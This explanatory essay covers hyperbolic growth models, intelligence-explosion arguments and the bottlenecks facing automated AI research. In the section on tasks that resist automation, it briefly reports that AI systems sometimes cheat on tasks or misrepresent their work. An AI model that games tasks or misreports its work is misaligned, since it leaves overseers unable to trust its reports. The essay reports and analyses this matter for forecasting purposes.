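| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, Australians had boomerangs and polished stone tools, and Tasmanians had neither. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer puts the chance of this ranking at 1 in 24 if population had no effect on technology, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

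Those odds overstate the evidence for the theory, because land area could affect technology in other ways. A larger landmass is more likely to contain plants and animals that people can domesticate, and the Old World had wheat, rice, cattle and horses. That alone could produce the same ranking. The model also underestimates the population density of the Americas by a factor of six. The best evidence for the mechanism is that Tasmanians once made bone tools but lost the ability, which suggests that a few thousand people may be too few even to preserve what their ancestors knew.

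### How the loop broke

Kremer's fuller model also explains why the acceleration ended. Women can have only so many children, which limits how fast a population can grow. Once technology improves faster than that, income per person starts to rise. Richer families at first raise more children, but above a certain income they have fewer, partly because education is expensive and parents could earn more by working. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Economies kept growing, but the extra output went into machines instead of people, and Slate Star Codex points out that machines such as tractors can't invent things.

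The rise in incomes that the loop eventually produced also brought birth rates down, so it isn't consistent to draw a curve that removes falling birth rates as an obstacle but keeps the rise in incomes. The curve would be impossible in any case, because two years before doomsday the formula requires the population to double within a year.

New ideas also take more researchers to find than they used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues compared the growth of various technologies with the number of people working on them. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halved about every 13 years. Rich countries have kept growth steady by adding more and more researchers,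 which becomes difficult when the population stops growing.

This finding is compatible with the long acceleration, because growth can accelerate while ideas get harder to find if the resources devoted to finding them grow fast enough. Kremer considers an extreme case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. A constant number of inventors would then produce ever slower percentage growth. But if the population still grows with technology, its growth rate rises with the two-thirds power of its size, so doubling the population makes it grow 59 percent faster instead of twice as fast. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reaches a similar conclusion using a model with several inputs.

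### Random histories

David Roodman, who did this work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, studied the value of everything the world produces instead of its population. His series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. The model is roughly

growth rate = *s* × (output)^*B* + *δ* + random shocks

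The constant *δ* covers gains and losses that don't depend on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero and hyperbolic if *B* is above zero. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so doubling output makes growth about 46 percent faster.

The random shocks stand for events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Their effects last, because a society that loses half its output also grows more slowly afterwards. When Roodman ran the model many times from the same starting point, the economy exploded by 3000 BC in one run and still hadn't by AD 5000 in others. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a range of 16 years either way. It puts the chance that no explosion ever comes at only about 1 in 10⁶⁹, though Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible.

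That tiny probability assumes the model is right, and Roodman's own checks show that the model is partly wrong. He fitted it to the data up to each date and compared the next figure with its predictions. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predicted range, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Every figure since 1990 has been low in that range. If the world economy followed a smooth curve with *B* at 0.55 that reached infinity in 2047, it would grow by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019 and nearly 9 percent in 2026, but growth in the 2020s has averaged about 3 percent.

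Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could shoot up or crash. He also points out that standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists build in a steady rate of technical progress. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't make an explosion likely by any particular date.

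### Acceleration or a few jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the early data can't support any curve. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as ten thousand years of acceleration. When he fitted the population data up to 1700, the exponent came out between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth.

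Other figures in Kremer's paper show how much the early acceleration depends on the choice of population estimate. Its main series puts the population at 170 million in the year 1, while the midpoint of the range given by the demographer John Durand is 300 million. The calculation below starts from 4 million people in 10,000 BC and uses each author's figure for 1500.

| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to the year 1 | Growth per year, the year 1 to 1500 |
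|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.035% |

With the first estimate growth speeds up by well over half, and with the second it slows down.

In reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for these centuries are probably too noisy to use. He still preferred continuous acceleration, because modelling history as separate exponential phases takes more adjustable numbers and fits the period after 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition from farming to industry needn't look like a tidy sum of exponentials, and that foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to grow for different reasons. Farmers, for example, can accumulate draft animals and cleared land more easily than nomads can. Both sides rely heavily on general judgements about history, because the data can't be used to settle the question.

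Roodman objected that Garfinkel's essay mostly tests whether the growth rate is proportional to size, even though any exponent above zero also leads to infinity. He granted that growth may well have accelerated in separate episodes, but noted that this view offers little reassurance about the future. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of exponential phases and projected from the earlier jumps between them that the economy might next double in days or weeks. That projection is at least as speculative as Roodman's because it rests on very few jumps.

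### Turning money into researchers

One argument for another acceleration doesn't depend on ancient population figures. In the old loop, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. A rich society can't easily buy more people, though it can send more of them to university. Slate Star Codex argues that AI could restore the loop, because money could buy AI systems that do research. Their discoveries would raise output, which would pay for more AI systems.

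Alexander, who credits Christiano with most of the good ideas in the essay, says the AI systems needn't be much cleverer than people. But in a comment below the essay, he doubts that AI that only assists human researchers would be enough to restart hyperbolic growth. If one assistant doubles a scientist's progress, a second won't triple it, so the number of scientists still limits research. Hyperbolic growth can resume only if more money keeps buying faster research.

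This is a better argument than extending the curve, because it explains why the acceleration stopped and what would have to change for it to resume. A new loop could run much faster than the old one, since a child takes about twenty years to become a researcher, while a computer can copy a program in minutes. But the copies need chips and electricity, and their ideas have to increase output enough to pay for more of both. Alexander expects growth to hit another bottleneck eventually, but he doesn't say which one or when.

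## The intelligence explosion and the equations behind it

Scott Alexander's loop depends on money, because a richer economy can buy more AI researchers. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on early computers with Alan Turing, made an older argument that requires only machines that are good at designing machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design even better ones, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

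### From "unquestionably" to a list of obstacles

Good was much less certain about everything else. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He estimated that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, and doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million before seeing the machine work. He based his certainty about what would follow the first such machine on its definition, which guarantees that the machine designs better than people do, but not that each later improvement will be as large or come as quickly as the one before.

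In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) made this missing step explicit. His argument depends on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He doubts that they would stop an explosion, because small differences between people can matter enormously. His example is Turing, who helped design the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But one exceptional person is weak evidence about what would happen over many generations of machines.

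Chalmers also says that each of his premises holds only "absent defeaters". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that this means absent anything that might get in the way. But Chalmers's published definition covers only things that prevent a system from using an ability it has, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research. Diminishing returns don't count, because they would mean that the ability was missing and the premise was false. This answers most of the complaint, but Chalmers admits that limited resources are a borderline case. For example, it is unclear whether a machine has the ability to create a better successor if it can design one but lacks the chips to build it. If a shortage of chips counts as a defeater, his conclusion leaves out what may be the main bottleneck.

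Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the obstacles into the bottom of a fraction:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If the system supplies that effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, growth is exponential when recalcitrance stays constant but only linear when recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Bostrom expected growth to be fast or fairly fast, partly because an AI might have spare computing power and a large stock of written material to draw on. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, objected that these are one-off gains and that AI developers had probably used them up already. The formula can't settle the disagreement,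 because any rate of progress fits it unless recalcitrance is measured separately.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what returns an AI would get from putting its cognitive work into improving itself. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to *k* new ones. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if *k* is above one. If AI's returns are like a *k* below one, perhaps because each further gain takes exponentially more thought, the process fizzles. If they are like a *k* well above one, a single AI might pull far ahead of everyone else.

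He favours high returns, partly because human inventors have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do something similar. That is a good reason not to take past growth as an upper limit, but we can't tell from it how hard the next improvement to an AI will be.

Yudkowsky also describes a graph by the futurist Ray Kurzweil in which computing power kept growing at its historical pace even after a $1,000 computer equalled a billion human brains. Yudkowsky asked why designers with so much more thinking power would improve chips no faster than human engineers had. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. The curve would stay the same only if chips got harder to improve exactly as fast as their designers got better, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect this. Extending a trend can therefore underestimate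 progress as well as exaggerate it.

Robin Hanson objects to the idea of one AI racing ahead, and he debated it with Yudkowsky in blog posts that became a book in 2013. As Yudkowsky describes Hanson's view, no single system would contribute more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, so AI would improve mainly through the work of the whole economy. Growth would rise gradually until the economy doubled in somewhere between a month and a year. Hanson disputes where the acceleration would happen more than whether it would. More recent versions of the intelligence explosion argument avoid part of his objection because they consider all the AI researchers that developers can run, instead of one machine rewriting itself.

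The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), rejects the growth assumptions themselves as scientifically implausible. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

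Whether gains are linear depends on the units, though. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so 400 more points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out. Returns to hardware also aren't the same as returns to research on software. Yudkowsky cites figures on which Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700. The later program Deep Rybka 3 had one of 3,202 with a fifth of the computing power. (The two ratings come from different pools of opponents, so the comparison is rough.)

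### The standard model

Recent models start with AI systems that can do research as well as people can. They mostly measure software efficiency rather than intelligence. Software efficiency is the amount of useful work software gets out of a given set of chips, so it suits the study of a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips.

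The usual starting point is an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is software efficiency, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it increases, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If *λ* is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 52 percent faster. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *β* is 0.5 and the amount of research labour stays the same, the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls by 29 percent each time efficiency doubles. With a constant number of human researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing.

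If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how many copies of it the available chips can run. This equals compute, *C*, multiplied by efficiency, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce without a single extra chip. Replacing *L* in Jones's equation and dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *g*:

*g* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

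When efficiency doubles, the larger workforce multiplies growth by 2^*λ*, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^*β*. Growth therefore accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, or equivalently if the ratio *λ*/*β*, called *r* or the returns to research effort, is greater than one. Researchers can estimate *r* from a period of steady growth, when it equals the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

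Ord also uses *r*, but for a different quantity, 1 + *λ* − *β*. The threshold is one in both cases, but other values don't match. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, *λ*/*β* is 1.2 and Ord's *r* is 1.1.

### How long a tenfold acceleration takes

With compute constant, *g* changes only because *A* does. Since *A* grows at the rate *g*, and *g* is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), the growth rate itself grows at (*λ* − *β*) × *g*:

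d*g*/d*t* = (*λ* − *β*) × *g*²

This means that 1/*g* falls by the same amount, *λ* − *β*, every year. Growth is ten times as fast when 1/*g* has lost nine tenths of its starting value, so the wait in years is

0.9 / ((*λ* − *β*) × *g*)

where *g* is now the initial growth rate. The table assumes that *g* starts at 1 per year, which means that efficiency is initially growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

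| *λ* | *β* | *r* | Time until growth is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency by then | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 9 years | 10 billion times | 10 years |
| 1 | 0.833 | 1.2 | 5.4 years | 1 million times | 6 years |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 2 years | 170 times | 2.2 years |

Two cases have the same *r* but quite different speeds, so *r* indicates whether growth accelerates but not how soon. The size of the efficiency gains matters just as much. In the nine-year case, growth speeds up tenfold only after software has become ten billion times as efficient. If software could improve at most a millionfold, growth would reach about four times its initial rate before hitting that limit. The two-year case requires far smaller efficiency gains and is much more plausible as an explosion.

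Efficiency can still rise a great deal when *r* is below one. If *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.6, it rises about a thousandfold in ten years, even though growth falls to half its initial rate over that time.

### What the equation holds fixed

The calculation keeps the number of chips constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the same assumption because new chips probably aren't part of the feedback loop over short periods. The assumption is reasonable for two years but not for nine, because companies would normally build many chips in that time. The nine-year figure is therefore not a forecast, and growth could speed up sooner with more chips.

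The equation also keeps *λ* and *β* constant while efficiency improves by factors of a hundred or a billion. Researchers can estimate the two exponents only from past progress, and ideas may not keep getting harder to find at the same rate. The equation also has no upper limit on efficiency.

The equation also assumes that AI already does all the research. Companies report that AI speeds up their research, which is a weaker condition because human researchers still limit how much gets done. Labour is the equation's only input, so it leaves out the computing power researchers need to test their ideas.

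Ord notes that the model describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not necessarily cleverer. He thinks this makes the model something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. His point is fair with respect to labour, but the equation leaves out limits that could make real progress slower than it predicts.

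### Growth in steps

In the standard equation, any growth that accelerates will reach infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this isn't true of accelerating growth in general. If d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A* × log *A*, for example, growth keeps speeding up but *A* is finite at every date. This could happen if each researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn from one another. Ord admits that this case is narrow and could easily fail to hold if ideas tended to get even slightly harder to find.

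His more important result concerns what he calls the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. The standard equation treats every small gain in software as if it immediately sped up research. In practice, a company may have to train and test a new model before its researchers can use it. Yudkowsky's reactor shows how much this delay can matter. With a *k* of 1.0006, its neutrons doubled every two minutes because a small share of them emerged late. If they had all emerged promptly, they would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

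If cycles have a minimum length, only a finite number fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* stays finite, however large the gains. *A* can become infinite in a finite time only if the cycles shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.

In computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, AIs doing research double the speed of the computers they run on, which halves the time they need for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total, at which point the computers' speed would become infinite. But if the doublings took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total time would grow without limit, and the speed would never become infinite.

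Adding a fixed cycle to the two-year case shows the practical difference. Suppose that the AI researchers work through each cycle with the software they had at its start, and then switch to the improved version. Efficiency, starting from 1, would grow like this:

| After | No delay | Three-month cycles | One-year cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 2 years | 167 | 15 | 4.7 |
| 3 years | Already infinite | 500 | 14 |
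| 4 years | Already infinite | 59 million | 61 |

If each cycle takes at least three months, progress never becomes infinite, but the explosion is delayed by only about a year. A one-year minimum slows it far more. In practice, the length of the shortest possible cycle therefore matters more than whether the curve ever becomes vertical. Ord cautions that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary AI progress every year.

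Cycles may not shorten on their own. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next one arrive sooner, and that checking new systems may take more resources over time. Ord finds it plausible that growth will accelerate while automation shortens the cycles, then settle into a fast exponential once the cycles can't get any shorter. Eventually it would level off at some limit, such as the limit of what silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow.

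It would be hard to tell from early figures which path we were on. If monthly growth went from 10 percent to 20 to 30 and continued in that pattern, it would accelerate forever without reaching infinity, but the first few months would look like the start of a hyperbola. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

### Efficiency and capability

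The standard model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, an assumption that Ord's cycles don't change. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

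Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. The tasks are weak links, meaning that their elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is below one.

Efficiency alone eventually runs into the tasks that only people can do. If AI does a share *s* of the tasks in unlimited amounts and all the human researchers move to the rest, total research can rise at most by a factor of

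(1 / (1 − *s*))^(1/(1−*σ*))

With an elasticity of one half, AI that does half the tasks can at most quadruple research, and AI that does 90 percent can at most multiply it by 100. The exponent is larger than in Jones and Tonetti's formula for GDP because this calculation assumes that people move to the tasks AI doesn't do.

Improving capability alone fails for a different reason. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no more work out of each chip, developers have to spread the same computing power over more tasks, so the research workforce stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find.

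An explosion therefore occurs only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles both efficiency (the familiar condition that *r* exceeds one) and the limit that human-only tasks place on research. In the long run, the lower of these two returns determines whether growth accelerates.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has recently grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and research staff by about 2.4. Dividing the logarithms of these factors gives an *r* of 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people.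 Tadepalli then removes the part of this progress that came from more training compute and gets returns to capability of 3.45.

These estimates are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges based on published evidence. The condition for efficiency held in 56 percent of them, the condition for capability in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges. The finding that efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations is more robust. The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency is growing. The four estimates that Tadepalli combines range from about 9 percent to more than a tripling each year.

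The capability estimate may be too optimistic. METR's tasks are mostly routine professional computer work, and Ord observes that a system perfectly reliable at such tasks could have an infinite time horizon while still lacking creativity or the ability to keep learning. If choosing what to investigate is much harder to automate than writing code, capability could be the real limit.

The model could also be too pessimistic. It counts superhuman research judgement only as extra efficiency, and it always leaves some tasks to people. If AI took over every task, the condition for capability would disappear and only *r* would matter, as in the standard equation. But both the model and the standard equation leave out the computing power that experiments need.

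## What could slow automated AI research

Once AI systems can do AI research, a shortage of researchers will no longer hold it back. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large the new workforce could be. OpenAI alone could produce about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day with the chips it has for running trained models. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If that counts as a researcher's working day, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the token count is off by a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's, and that OpenAI would use all of those chips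 for research, including the ones it now uses to serve customers.

Even a workforce that size might not speed up progress very much, because research depends on more than the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, discuss diminishing returns, limits on data and on compute for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and steps that simply take time. They think AI research could overcome all of these obstacles, but they call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

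### Diminishing returns

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. A growing AI workforce can more than make up for this only if the returns to research effort, *r*, are above one.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* in three areas of AI by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of published papers grew. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, the only interval entirely above one.

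Chan and colleagues use these figures to calculate how fast an explosion would be. Averaged over the three areas, the exponents in the standard growth equation are *λ* = 1.40 for research labour and *β* = 1.01 for the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Growth is ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the first nine take 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks.

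The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, that doubling software quality doubles the effective number of AI researchers, that *r* never falls, and that nobody runs short of chips or data.

There is something odd about the averages, too. An exponent of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally keep *λ* at or below one. The table keeps the ratio *λ*/*β* at 1.39 and the initial growth rate the same, but tries lower values of *λ*. (The first row is faster than 17 months because it stops at exactly tenfold and lets growth speed up during each doubling.)

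| *λ* | Time until growth is ten times as fast | Gain in software quality by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.2 years | 370 times |
| 1 | 1.7 years | 3,900 times |
| 0.6 | 2.9 years | 1 million times |

The wait is fairly short in every row, but the last one requires a millionfold improvement in software, which may not be possible.

The estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. Paper counts miss ideas from elsewhere, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which researchers first developed for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including academic research in AI companies' inputs would raise *r*, because academia has grown more slowly. But companies were adding chips very quickly throughout this period, and some software gains may have depended on that. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training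 runs but relatively small ones in small runs. So *r* would probably be lower with a fixed number of chips. The estimate for computer chess in Tadepalli's collection of published estimates is only 0.83.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* without relying on papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled each year. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input and staff for one third, these rates give an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

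Researchers can sometimes escape diminishing returns by opening a new line of work where many easy improvements remain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. Around that time, companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But we can't infer from one such jump how many more are left.

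### Compute for experiments

AI companies use most of their research chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released. Twenty million AI researchers would have to share the remaining chips for their experiments, and running the researchers would take chips too.

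How much this matters depends on whether good researchers can make up for running fewer experiments, for example by designing them better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, chips became much cheaper relative to salaries, and each 1 percent fall in their relative price went with a rise of about 2.6 percent in research compute per employee. On this reading, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, well above one, so plentiful researchers can largely replace scarce chips.

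Their other reading assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models have grown so fast that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the data are consistent with zero, which would mean extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In that case, a software-driven explosion could happen only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. If that were true, human researchers could have set one off without AI.

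Both results rest on only 27 annual observations. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments and puts the same compute figures on both sides of their second equation. They admit that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that research compute is nine times training compute rather than a third of it, although the two sources may be counting different things. A wrong but constant ratio would not distort the elasticities, but if companies have shifted their spending towards experiments over the years, both could be far off.

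Ho and Whitfill consider a case in between, with an elasticity of exactly one. More researchers always help, but they provide only a third of the research input, so *r* has to be divided by three. This lowers the range from 1.2 to 1.9 down to 0.4 to 0.6, and progress slows. Only the top of the interval for language models stays above one. Chan and colleagues' figure of a year and a half is therefore a poor forecast for a company with a fixed number of chips, because the same estimates imply no explosion once compute is included in this way.

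A shortage of experiments also doesn't rule out a large speedup in AI research. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an elasticity of about 0.83 means that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The table shows how the maximum speedup changes with the elasticity if researchers and compute initially matter equally.

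| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |

Compute is a bottleneck in every row, since adding researchers can't raise the speed of progress above the ceiling. But at 30 times today's speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take 12 days. Saying that compute will be a bottleneck therefore doesn't tell us whether progress will double in speed or decades of advances will happen in a year.

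Developers could also test more ideas on the same chips by running smaller experiments. If a training run a thousandth of the usual size reliably predicts the result at full scale, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Researchers already extrapolate from small runs, but some ideas work only in large ones. A study by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms have improved training efficiency by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scales but by only 1.5 at small ones. If that pattern holds, AI researchers could invent better methods that bring little benefit until the developer has more chips.

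AI companies could fairly easily collect more direct evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Data

Language models have learned mostly from text people put on the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that this supply is growing too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for systems that are better than they are.

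Developers already have a partial solution to this. In mathematics and programming, a model can make many attempts at a problem, let a computer check them and learn from the ones that work. Parts of AI research suit this method well, because an AI system can change training code and soon see whether it runs faster. In biology, by contrast, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive laboratory test.

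The forum post *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would mainly get better at its own tests, and would need data from real use to become good at anything else. This is a strong objection to the idea that automated AI research would quickly produce an AI that excels at everything. It is a weaker objection to the feedback loop, which, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, needs only the skills that improve algorithms. AI could therefore speed up AI research while improving much more slowly at work that computers can't easily check.

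Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, thinks most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. A group at Epoch AI argues that better algorithms have mostly made the same data go further. If so, a shortage of data should matter less. AI companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

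### Tasks that resist automation

If people must still do some essential part of the research, they limit the total amount of research, but that limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, with an elasticity of one half, the ceiling on research quadruples every year if AI halves the human share of tasks every year. Research can therefore keep accelerating even while people remain a bottleneck. If the human share stops falling at 1 percent, the ceiling stays at 10,000 times what people could do alone.

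*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the whole economy. In its model, progress in one field of research helps others, as better chips help software research, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns, and bottlenecks don't change this as long as automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years.

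The result refutes the claim that an intelligence explosion must wait until AI can do every task. It doesn't show that automation will be fast enough, because nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. Progress in other fields and a growing economy also contribute to the six years, so they don't describe an explosion from software alone.

In the opposite case, progress speeds up for a while and then slows. Cunningham and colleagues imagine that training a model involves two processes and that AI can improve only one of them. If each process initially uses half the compute, even eliminating one's compute use entirely only doubles overall efficiency. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. For a while, rapid gains on the part AI can improve could look just like the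 start of an intelligence explosion.

Choosing what to investigate may be one of the harder tasks for AI, though the evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and others in which AI-generated research ideas got high ratings compared with human ones. They also cite a 2026 finding by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra that AI systems had weaknesses both in judging what was worth trying and in carrying it out. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people still have to step in.

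Anthropic's results on its own research are more favourable to AI. It compared AI and human decisions about what to do in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, did better than the human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the best evidence for an acceleration. But picking a good next step in a project is easier than finding a new direction for a whole field.

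### Training runs that take months

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't make it finish sooner. If progress were ten times as fast as today, those three months would bring two and a half years of advances at the current pace, so the model's training methods would be badly outdated by the end. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. In the two-year example based on Ord's analysis, cycles of at least three months delayed the explosion by about a year.

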